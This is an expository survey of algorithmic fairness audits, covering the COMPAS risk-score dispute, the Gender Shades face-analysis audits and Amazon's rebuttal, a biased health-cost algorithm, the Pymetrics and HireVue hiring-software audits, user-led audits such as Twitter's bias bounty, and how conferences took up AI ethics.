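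The reporters also ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They found that a Black defendant was 45% more likely to get a higher score than a white defendant of the same sex and age group with the same number of prior offences and later record. This is weaker evidence than the table because age affected the score more than race did, and the reporters grouped ages into only three brackets. If Black defendants tended to be younger within a bracket, some of the effect of age would look like an effect of race.

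Northpointe's reviewers found a small mistake in ProPublica's analysis. In *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters conceded that four of 10,985 defendants had overlapping time intervals in one dataset, and said that removing them would not change the result. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported a more important error. The reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if police had not rearrested them, but had kept many such people if police had. This raised the apparent rearrest rate from about 36% to 45% and inflated the positive predictive values. It barely affected the widely reported finding, which concerned false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate is calculated only among people whom police did not rearrest, and the false negative rate only among people whom they did, so including too many rearrested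 people changes neither rate much.

None of this showed how COMPAS reached its scores. Northpointe told ProPublica the basics of the formula but kept the calculations secret. Outsiders could not be sure which inputs the formula used. ProPublica wrote that Northpointe derived the scores from 137 questions, but in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study, the company objected that most of those questions play no part in the risk score.

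### How both sides could be right

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test. A judge who reads a score does not yet know whether the defendant will reoffend, so the judge needs a given score to mean the same risk for every defendant. COMPAS did well by that standard. Among people with a medium or high score, police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white ones.

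In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) distinguished two versions of this standard. A score is "calibrated" if, at every value from 1 to 10, the same share of each group reoffends. It satisfies "predictive parity" at a particular cutoff if the same share of each group reoffends among everyone above the cutoff (equal positive predictive values). A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because one group may have more people just above the cutoff and the other more people far above it. Using ProPublica's data, Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the relevant cutoffs, but that its error rates differed between the groups across the whole range of cutoffs, including the higher one that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

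She then showed that this combination was unavoidable. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. The score correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate, and it wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR people, where FPR is the false positive rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. So

N × (1 − p) × FPR = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

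and dividing both sides by N × (1 − p) gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a risk score has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, but 500 people reoffend in the first group and 300 in the second. In the first group, the score correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Since 60% of flags are correct, it flags 500 people in all, so it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group, it correctly flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and flags 300 people in all, so it wrongly flags 120 of the 700 people who don't reoffend, a rate of 0.17. The false positive rates differ only because the groups reoffend at different rates.

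To equalize the false positive rates while keeping the same PPV, the designer could lower the first group's rate to 0.17, but the score would then flag only about 26% of that group's reoffenders, against 60% in the second group. Raising the second group's rate to 0.40 is impossible, because the score would have to flag 140% of that group's reoffenders. When base rates differ, a score that makes mistakes can have equal PPVs or equal false positive and false negative rates, but not all three. The same is true of a judge who sorts defendants by intuition, since the identity involves only counts of people.

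Broward's figures necessarily satisfy the identity. With the numbers in the table, it gives false positive rates of 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.23 for white defendants. Chouldechova proved that some imbalance in the error rates must exist, but not that the false positive gap had to be this wide. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders (72% against 52%), which widened the gap. A different cutoff or a better predictor would have changed its size.

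Which measure to give up is a moral question, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The harm an error does depends largely on how a court uses the score. If a medium or high score added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6 months, more than white defendants in the same position. If a high score instead brought help with housing or addiction, a false positive would do much less harm. False negatives have victims too, and Chouldechova cites estimates that they do from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much harm as false positives. But the two errors harm different people, and someone who will not reoffend has a strong complaint if kept in jail because others of the same race were rearrested more often.

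Both sides also used arrests as a proxy for crimes, a problem that neither measure addresses. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing, and a score could predict arrests equally well for both groups while overstating how likely Black defendants are to commit crimes. ProPublica's figures show that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been rated higher risk. By themselves, the figures don't show that COMPAS would score two people with identical records differently because of race.

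### Gender Shades

Auditors of face analysis have the advantage that everyone agrees what a mistake is. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told a congressional committee that she took up the subject after face software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited gender classification, which labels the person in a photograph male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, all sold this feature to software developers through an API.

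The researchers first looked for test photographs and found the existing collections unsuitable, because a program could fail on most darker-skinned women and still score well. In IJB-A, a US government set meant to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a set made for testing gender classification, 86.2% had lighter skin.

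For "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) because these had many women in parliament and populations near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Parliamentary photographs are also easy for software to analyse, since the subjects face the camera in good light.

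The researchers classified skin colour using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify skin and its risk of cancer. The scale runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI. They preferred it to race because people of one race can have very different skin and racial categories change from country to country. Three people labelled the photographs, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly so that a labelling error of one step would seldom change a person's group. They labelled gender from names, titles and appearance, using only the two categories that the products offered.

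They ran the photographs through all three products in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of faces that each product put in the wrong category.

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

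Comparing error rates by gender alone or by skin color alone would have understated the problem. For example, Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, and nearly all of those it misclassified were women. The set contained about 270 darker-skinned women, too many for chance to plausibly explain gaps this large.

Photograph quality was a more serious rival explanation, because almost all the lighter-skinned people were European and the European photographs tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African members, who had consistent photographs and included 91 people with lighter skin and 346 with darker skin. The pattern held, with Microsoft's software misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. This doesn't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors, because, as they point out, it may go along with facial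 shapes or ways of presenting oneself as a woman that were rare in the training data.

### The re-audit

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, in a paper that did not name them, and named them publicly the following February. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested the products again on the same photographs. They added products from Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition service to police, and from Kairos, a small face recognition firm. Their 2019 paper, *Actionable Auditing*, reported large improvements from the first three companies.

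| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | – | 22.5% | – | 6.6% |
| Amazon | – | 31.4% | – | 8.7% |

IBM released a new version of its system 66 days after the researchers' notice, and Microsoft and Megvii released theirs after about six months. Every company's system still performed worst on darker-skinned women. Amazon's and Kairos's systems made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

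IBM had published an error rate of 3.46% for its new version on darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate Buolamwini and Raji found. IBM used its own replica of the test and counted only the answers in which the software was at least 99% confident. Buolamwini and Raji counted every answer, as a developer would who simply took the label the software returned. The two figures describe different ways of using the same product, and the gap between them shows how much an auditor's choice of threshold can matter.

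The improvement might also be smaller on other photographs. The companies did not have the test photographs, but they could have rebuilt the set from information in the first paper and tuned their software to it. Nobody had yet tested the new versions on a separate set of faces with the same balance.

### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, who ran the AI business at Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), called the re-audit paper misleading in the AWS post *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

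Wood's main complaint was that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which describes a face, and drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. Rekognition uses different technology and training data for each, and police use facial recognition to look for suspects. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, sided with Amazon and said nearly all press coverage had confused the two. Amazon was right about the distinction. A 31% error rate in guessing gender does not establish how often Rekognition would match a photograph to the wrong person, and the researchers had contributed to the confusion by describing their targets as "commercial facial recognition products".

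They answered that any system that analyses faces needs testing for bias, whatever its task. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises Buolamwini's further point that police can use gender labels to narrow a search. In her testimony to Congress, Buolamwini cited a report that IBM had given New York police tools for searching video by skin tone and hair colour. These replies show that errors in facial analysis can do harm, but the audit did not test facial recognition.

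Amazon also objected that the paper did not state a confidence threshold, and said it told police to act only on matches with at least 99% confidence. But that advice concerned recognition, which Amazon had just insisted was separate from the gender labelling the paper tested. Buolamwini also noted that software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, did not follow the advice. A spokesperson told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later added that it used the matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

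A third objection was that the researchers had tested an old version of Rekognition. Amazon had updated it in November 2018, three months after the test and two months before the paper came out. Any audit of software that changes this often will have that problem. Buolamwini asked how many customers had switched to the new version, because those who hadn't would still get the old errors.

Wood replied that Amazon staff had run the new version on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. In a separate recognition test, they compared parliamentary photographs with a million other faces and got no false matches at the 99% threshold. But Amazon did not release the photographs, and Buolamwini objected that nobody could judge the test without knowing who was in them. An African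 American group may include many people with fairly light skin, so equal accuracy across ethnic groups does not rule out a gap by skin type. Amazon also did not report how many true matches Rekognition missed at 99%, which matters because a strict enough threshold will remove false matches from almost any system.

In the spring of 2019, AI researchers published an open letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. According to DevClass' *AI researchers call on AWS to stop flogging face recog tech*, it had 55 signatories at first, including employees of Google, Microsoft and Facebook and a former chief scientist of Amazon Web Services. Some signatories worked for Amazon's competitors, but those companies sold similar technology and had little to gain from a general campaign against it. Buolamwini (2019), in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition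 technology for policing*, had already argued that better accuracy would not solve the problem, because police can abuse an accurate system too.

### The government's tests of face recognition

In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a much larger study, which tested face recognition itself. It ran 189 algorithms from most of the industry's developers on about 18 million photographs from police, visa, immigration and border records.

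The agency tested two tasks. In one-to-one matching, software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face, and a false positive means accepting a stranger. For many algorithms, false positives in this task were 10 to 100 times more common among Asian and African American faces than among white ones. In one-to-many matching, software searches a database for a face, and a false positive can put an innocent person on a list of suspects. African American women had the highest false positive rates in these searches.

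The algorithms varied widely. Many from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. Some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no measurable difference between groups, so the gaps are not inherent in the technology.

The NIST study largely answers the complaint that concern about face recognition was based on tests of something else. It can't settle the argument over Rekognition, though, because NIST tests software that developers submit, and Amazon didn't submit any. Amazon had said that its system could not be downloaded for testing elsewhere.

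### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers use software to pick out patients with complicated illnesses for extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and easier access to appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product that gave every patient at a large teaching hospital a risk score. The hospital automatically considered patients in the top 3% for its extra-care programme and asked doctors about the rest of the top 45%.

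The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Around the cutoff for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The software did not use race as an input. The bias arose because its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Sicker people generally need more treatment, so cost partly reflects illness, but Black patients in the United States often get less care for the same illness, because of poorer access to doctors, among other reasons. In the study, their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to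 rank Black patients below equally sick white patients.

Cost was an imperfect proxy for health, as arrests were for crime in the COMPAS case, but here the researchers could also measure health. The algorithm predicted cost about equally accurately for Black and white patients and would have passed a calibration test of the kind Northpointe relied on, but it failed when tested against health.

To measure the effect of the bias, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick in both groups. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation assumed full knowledge of every patient's illness, which no real predictor has. The researchers also trained new predictors on the hospital's data. Black patients made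 up 14.1% of the top 3% when the predictor estimated cost, and 26.7% when it estimated the number of chronic conditions. Changing the prediction target made up a good part of the shortfall in Black patients selected, without any new data.

An auditor with only black-box access could not have found this bias. By submitting invented patients, the auditor would have seen that race made no difference to the score, and might have declared the product fair. Obermeyer and colleagues had real patients' scores and outcome records, and they knew what quantity the developers had trained the software to predict. They relied mostly on what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, together with outcome data that only a customer such as a hospital holds, and did not need to read the model's parameters.

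### What followed each audit

Gender Shades has the best evidence of an effect on products. The audited companies' error rates fell within months, most of all for the group the audit had singled out, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their new versions. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had measured those two companies in 2017. Their error rates in 2018 were similar to those of the first three companies in 2017, which fits the idea that a company improves once an auditor names it, but Amazon and Kairos may also have been improving from a worse start.

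IBM described its contact with Buolamwini as "a very fruitful relationship" that informed its new database of a million faces, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). But the database created another problem, because IBM had taken the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where people had posted them under open licences without knowing that they might help train face recognition.

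The vendor of the health algorithm repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to test a version that predicted health as well as cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The trial succeeded, but it is less clear how soon hospitals got a corrected product. New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the vendor's parent company, about the findings as soon as the study appeared.

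Northpointe, by contrast, defended COMPAS, which met the company's own definition of fairness. This may be the main reason the audits turned out so differently. Nobody at IBM or Microsoft defended misclassifying a third of darker-skinned women, and the health vendor would have struggled to defend giving sicker patients less care. ProPublica's analysis had other effects. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited it in a decision limiting how courts may use risk scores, according to a column in the AI Incident Database that is otherwise critical of the analysis. ProPublica also published its data, and researchers have tested definitions of fairness on that data, including its error, ever since.

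It is harder to credit the face audits with the best-known event that people connect with them. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition business, Amazon stopped selling Rekognition to police for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law. The audits had supplied arguments, and Amazon shareholders and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited Gender Shades in letters about police use of face recognition. But Amazon kept selling Rekognition to police for well over a year after the re-audit, and it stopped within weeks of the start of nationwide protests over police killings of Black Americans.

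## Audits by companies, hired firms and users, from 2018

The auditors of COMPAS, face analysis and the health algorithm tested products that were already in use, but a company's own staff can test a product before release. According to the Brookings think tank's *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (2021), Amazon discovered that its tool for analysing CVs was biased against women and eventually shut it down. Amazon told nobody outside the company, and the public learned of it in 2018 from a Reuters reporter.

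### An in-house audit in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, sets out a procedure for auditing a product before launch. They borrowed much of it from aerospace and medicine. US law, for example, requires makers of medical devices to keep records that let an inspector reconstruct how they designed each device.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
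|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the product's purpose, whom it may affect and which principles it must meet | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them, and start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved; interview findings; failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Gather the engineers' records and look for gaps | Audit checklist; model cards; datasheets |
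| Testing | Try to make the product fail, starting with the worst risks | Test results; chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and advise on launch | Plan for fixing problems; design history file; summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented company that wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles. During scoping, the auditors ask independent experts and people from marginalised groups to join the ethical review, because engineers may not notice their own assumptions. The product looks harmless at this point, since the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer.

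In the mapping stage, the auditors begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a safety engineering technique that lists the ways a design could fail and the effects of each failure. They realise that the camera may not work for autistic people who express emotion differently, or for people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is unusual.

The auditors then collect documents, and two kinds are especially useful. A **model card** describes how engineers built a model, what it is for, and how it performs for different groups of people. A **datasheet** gives similar information about a dataset, including how its makers collected the data and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting it. Ideally the product team writes both documents during development, and the auditors use them to decide what to test. If they are missing, the auditors may have to write them. In the photo booth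 example, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger, and the model card warns against taking a smile as proof of happiness.

In the testing stage, the auditors choose inputs that should provoke the failures on their list. They rate each risk as high, medium or low, based on how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. Finally, they might agree with the engineers to retrain the model on more varied photographs, or to leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. For a second invented client, which wants software to screen reports of child abuse, they might advise cancelling the project because a false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death.

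The procedure doesn't specify what result counts as passing. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal a model's error rates must be, but say only that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. They also concede that in-house auditors share their employer's interests. Both clients in the paper are invented, so it can't show whether a real company would drop a profitable project on its auditors' advice.

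### Testing the system and inspecting the company

Most of the audits described so far tested a system's behaviour by comparing what it did with different people or inputs. Other auditors follow the example of finance and workplace safety and inspect a company's procedures, including how it trains staff, gathers data, tests products and monitors them after launch.

Testing a system's behaviour often needs no permission and can provide direct evidence of discrimination, but rarely explains the cause. If a test shows that a hiring tool rejects too many qualified women, an auditor with access to internal procedures might discover that the company's own test data included hardly any women. Correcting that would also protect applicants screened by the company's next product. Procedures alone are weak evidence, however, because a company can complete every form and still sell a biased tool, a problem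 safety inspectors have long known about.

This is a good reason to test the system as part of a wider review of the company, as Raji and colleagues propose. In practice, the two kinds of audit have developed separately, and researchers who work on one seldom talk to those who work on the other.

### The Pymetrics audit

Pymetrics, a start-up that screened job applicants, let outsiders examine its code and working methods. Client employers asked their best staff in a given job, typically 50 to 100 people, to play twelve computer games based on psychological experiments. Pymetrics then trained a model to pick out applicants who played like them. Before releasing the model, it ran a fairness test on a separate set of players, usually more than 10,000, who had stated their sex and race. It promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths rule, which requires an impact ratio of at least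 0.8.

Researchers from Northeastern University in Boston checked this promise in the summer of 2020, under a contract with the company. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes five questions they investigated. They confirmed that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly for the seven groups that US regulators define, and that the models did not use sex or race as an input. They also acted as a dishonest client by feeding in manipulated data about "top employees", but could not get a biased model past the fairness test.

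Staff error was harder to rule out, because nothing in the software stopped a Pymetrics employee from releasing a model without testing it. The company relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

Last, the auditors examined how Pymetrics handled missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, Pymetrics filled the gap with the median value among players. The auditors found that some groups had more gaps than others, and that groups often played differently, so this method could have distorted the fairness test. They filled the gaps in several other ways, and the model still passed. They could not establish whether the players in the test set resembled the people who would apply.

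Wilson and colleagues concluded that Pymetrics had passed the audit, but they did not examine whether its games predict performance at work, which they felt unqualified to judge. They had also agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule, which a tool can satisfy while rejecting far more qualified women than qualified men.

They also did not look at combinations of sex and race. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 white men, 50 of 100 white women, 50 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. Then 45% of women and 55% of men pass, an impact ratio of 0.82. The ratio of Black to white pass rates is also 0.82, so the tool satisfies the rule for both sex and race. But Black women pass at two thirds the rate of white men. Pymetrics was interested in testing for this, but US regulators do not treat such combinations as protected groups. The company feared a legal dispute if it chose a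 less accurate model to meet a standard that is not in the regulations.

Pymetrics paid for the audit. The auditors had considered working for free, but thought this would set a bad precedent, because few people can afford to audit without pay and graduate students were doing some of the work. They took several steps to protect their independence:

- Pymetrics paid the university in the form of a grant, and paid in full before it saw the findings.
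- The auditors did not tell the company which tests they would run.
- They could publish any result, though not the company's code, data or internal manuals, after giving Pymetrics 30 days to fix problems.
- They posted the contract and budget on a public web page, *Algorithm Audits*, along with an agreement in which Wilson promised not to take a job with a competitor.

The auditors alone wrote the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. One section on proprietary methods was removed before publication at the company's request. But four of the conference paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive, Frida Polli.

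### The objection, and the case for cooperation

In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) used the Pymetrics paper as their main example of research with a conflict of interest. They objected that the company had funded the audit, helped set its limits and supplied half the authors. Reviews of medical research have found that studies funded by drug companies tend to favour the funder even when the methods are sound, partly because unfavourable results are less likely to be published. Young and colleagues doubted that anyone would have submitted the Pymetrics paper if the company had failed the audit.

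They also criticised FAccT, which published the paper. The conference hid authors' names from reviewers and did not yet require authors to disclose funding during review, so the reviewers may not have known who had paid. Wilson was on FAccT's executive committee when it accepted the paper.

Young and colleagues wanted the conference to go beyond the funding statements it had begun to collect and lead work on common standards and a registry of research funding across the field. They wanted it to give far more places, perhaps a majority, to activists and advocates, and to use paid focus groups to find out what would make attending worthwhile for them. They also wanted it to make room for open conflict between opposing views, because publishing them all in the same proceedings suggests an agreement that does not exist.

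Wilson and colleagues argue that the company's cooperation gave them access no outsider could have had. A confidentiality agreement allows experts to read a company's code without exposing it to competitors. The researchers hoped their example would persuade other companies to volunteer for audits.

The auditors' safeguards largely answer the suspicion that Pymetrics bought a favourable finding, since it had already paid and could not have stopped them from publishing a bad one. But writing the conference paper with the company was a mistake, because they had their own report to publish. The safeguards also can't prevent selection bias, since companies choose whether to be audited. Several months before it signed the contract, Pymetrics told Fortune (2019) that it planned to make the results public, which suggests that it expected to pass. If only confident companies agree to audits, the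 published audits will make the industry look fairer than it is, even if they are all accurate.

### Paid audits as publicity

Young and colleagues also complained that Pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited". The company post they cite dates from May 2020, before the audit, so it doesn't show that Pymetrics exploited the paper. But Polli did mention the audit to Axios, in *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, while speaking in favour of New York's law on hiring software.

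HireVue, another seller of hiring software, is a stronger example of a company using an audit as publicity. It hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by Cathy O'Neil. According to Brookings, ORCAA read the documents for one of HireVue's assessments and talked to staff and outside groups, but did not test any models or analyse the company's data. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to accept a non-disclosure agreement.

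Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity runs a certification course for AI auditors, told HR Brew (2022) that the HireVue and Pymetrics reports were each "a consulting gig", not an audit. That seems harsh on the Northeastern team, who read the code and tried to break it, but nobody had set a standard for distinguishing an audit from consulting.

Companies have good reasons to avoid a thorough audit. O'Neil told The Markup (2021) that lawyers often turn her down because the company would lose "plausible deniability" if she found a problem it couldn't fix. An auditor who depends on such clients will be tempted to keep the audit narrow. Brookings points out that the academics, who had other income, did the more thorough of the two audits, though two cases can't establish a pattern.

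Brookings proposes several safeguards, many of which the Pymetrics audit had already used. The auditor should be paid before delivering results, have no other financial tie to the company, keep the tests secret and be free to publish. The auditor should also examine a representative sample of models and avoid assuming that the company is honest. The Pymetrics audit did not fully meet this last safeguard, because Pymetrics drew the random sample of past projects and the auditors assumed that the code they received was the code in use, but they did watch an employee build and release a model as a check.

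Contracts alone can't ensure that auditors are careful. In finance, detailed standards limit an auditor's discretion, and clients and investors can sue an auditor who negligently misses a fraud. The auditor's reputation can also suffer, as Ernst & Young's did after it failed to spot an alleged $2 billion fraud at the payments company Wirecard. Careless auditors of hiring software face less risk, because rejected applicants seldom find out that the software discriminated. Brookings therefore recommends common standards for AI audits, backed by government oversight and legal liability.

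### What auditors say about their work

*Who Audits the Auditors?* is a study of the auditing field as a whole. The researchers catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing or closely related work, interviewed 10 leading figures and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit.

The auditors named two main barriers, which were persuading companies to accept an audit at all and the cost of doing one. Getting access was only part of the difficulty:

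| Barrier | Share of auditors |
|---|---|
| Had recommended changes that the company did not make | 80% |
| Had no commitment from the company to fix problems by a set time | 65% |
| Could not require changes before launch | 53% |
| Could not publish a report | 37% |

Of the contracted auditors, 58% lacked the data or technical access they needed, as did 50% of independent auditors and none of the in-house ones. Only 7% of auditors used a standard framework. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods, and seven provided any documentation and four provided results. The sample was small and mostly from the United States and Europe, so the percentages for auditors in general could easily be different.

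The researchers made six recommendations. Governments should require independent audits against clear standards, tell people when software makes decisions about them, make companies disclose the main findings, and set up a system for reporting harm. Auditors should involve the people most likely to suffer harm, and someone should evaluate the auditors themselves and perhaps accredit them. (California legislators have since considered a bill to register AI auditors with the state.)

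Almost all respondents (95%) supported compulsory audits. Most of them had never done an audit, so the result does not mainly reflect the views of auditors, who would profit from such a law. Far fewer supported accreditation, which some feared would become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups.

The recommendation to involve affected people addresses a gap in practice. About 41% of the auditors called such involvement critical, but only two supplied documents showing they had done it. One in-house auditor described workshops full of sticky notes that had never led to a change in a model.

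### Audits led by users

People affected by a system sometimes start an audit themselves. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) gives that name to cases where ordinary users notice a problem, compare experiences and test their suspicions together, often without knowing how the software works.

In one of the best-known cases, Twitter (now X) used software that predicted the most important part of a picture and cropped out the rest. Users noticed signs of bias, and Twitter's own study then confirmed that the software did not treat everyone fairly. Twitter began showing standard photographs uncropped in May 2021, according to its *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*.

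Twitter then published the cropping code and offered prizes for finding further harms. Security teams had long paid bounties for software flaws, but Tech Brew (2021) reports that Twitter called this the industry's first bounty for bias. The contest opened on 30 July 2021 and lasted little more than a week. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won the first prize of $3,500 for showing that the software favoured faces that looked slim, young, and light or warm in skin tone. Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people* reports that other entrants found the software cropped out elderly and disabled people and was biased against Arabic writing.

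AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but considered it small. Twitter had opened a fairly unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures from a dummy account, but not the one that orders people's timelines. Five winners shared $7,000 in prizes. Ordinary users had spotted the original problem, but the contest mainly attracted people who could analyse code, and the known winners were not typical users.

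Users can find problems that specialists miss, because users know their own communities and use products in ways nobody planned for. *WeAudit* (2025) cites several studies in which users found biases in image generators that expert auditors had not detected. Some of these biases concern a particular culture, such as stereotyped pictures of non-Western societies, and an auditor from elsewhere might not recognise them.

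In *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), users who audited search results asked who benefits from a ranking, who is left out and who is harmed. Expert auditors rarely ask these questions because they start from a chosen measure of relevance or fairness. But the users' expectations also led them to look for some kinds of harm and overlook others.

Software can help users audit a system without reading thousands of examples. IndieLabel, a tool described in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), has a person label a small sample of a language system's outputs. It then estimates how that person would judge the rest, with a technique that online shops use to recommend products. The user can look for cases where the system's outputs conflict with their own judgment.

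Chatbots and image generators are harder to audit with volunteers. People can type almost anything into them, so no group of volunteers can cover all the possibilities. Volunteers may also have to invent disturbing requests to test the system. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) adds that existing audits mostly capture harm that people can feel and report. They can miss harm that arises from how someone interacts with a personalised system.

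User reports show that a failure happens, but not how often, since people who have no trouble seldom write in. Users also need to see enough to suspect a problem. Anyone on Twitter could compare two cropped photographs, but a rejected job applicant can't see how the system treated other applicants.

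## How conferences took up ethics, 2014 to 2022

Several of the studies described so far appeared at two conferences first held in 2018. FAccT published Gender Shades, the five-stage procedure for in-house audits and the disputed Pymetrics paper, and AIES published the re-audit of face analysis. The large machine learning conferences acted later and tried a broader approach, asking every author to consider what harm their work might do.

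### From a workshop to two conferences

In December 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt ran a one-day workshop at NeurIPS called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), which became an annual event. But computer scientists get little credit for workshop papers, and lawyers and sociologists had little reason to attend a machine learning conference for a one-day workshop. In February 2018 researchers from this circle started a full conference in New York, later renamed FAccT, with refereed proceedings. AIES held its first meeting in New Orleans the same month.

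The new venues published work that had been hard to publish elsewhere. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified the 224 papers and abstracts that FAccT published from 2018 to 2021. It labelled 61% as science or engineering and 30% as humanities, social science or arts. Philosophy accounted for 11% and law for 10%, with some overlap. A third used qualitative evidence such as interviews. At NeurIPS, by contrast, *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) found that only 77 of the 1,898 papers from 2020 were mainly about the social aspects of machine learning. Referees at conferences like NeurIPS mostly look for a new method or theorem, whereas *Gender Shades* was important for its findings.

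One member of the FAccT community told Laufer and colleagues that a separate conference might isolate people who care about values from the rest of computer science. The rule NeurIPS introduced in 2020 reached thousands of authors who would not have gone to FAccT.

### The impact statement and the checklist

In 2020, NeurIPS required every submission to include a section on the work's "broader impact", covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both good and bad. The section did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that it did not apply.

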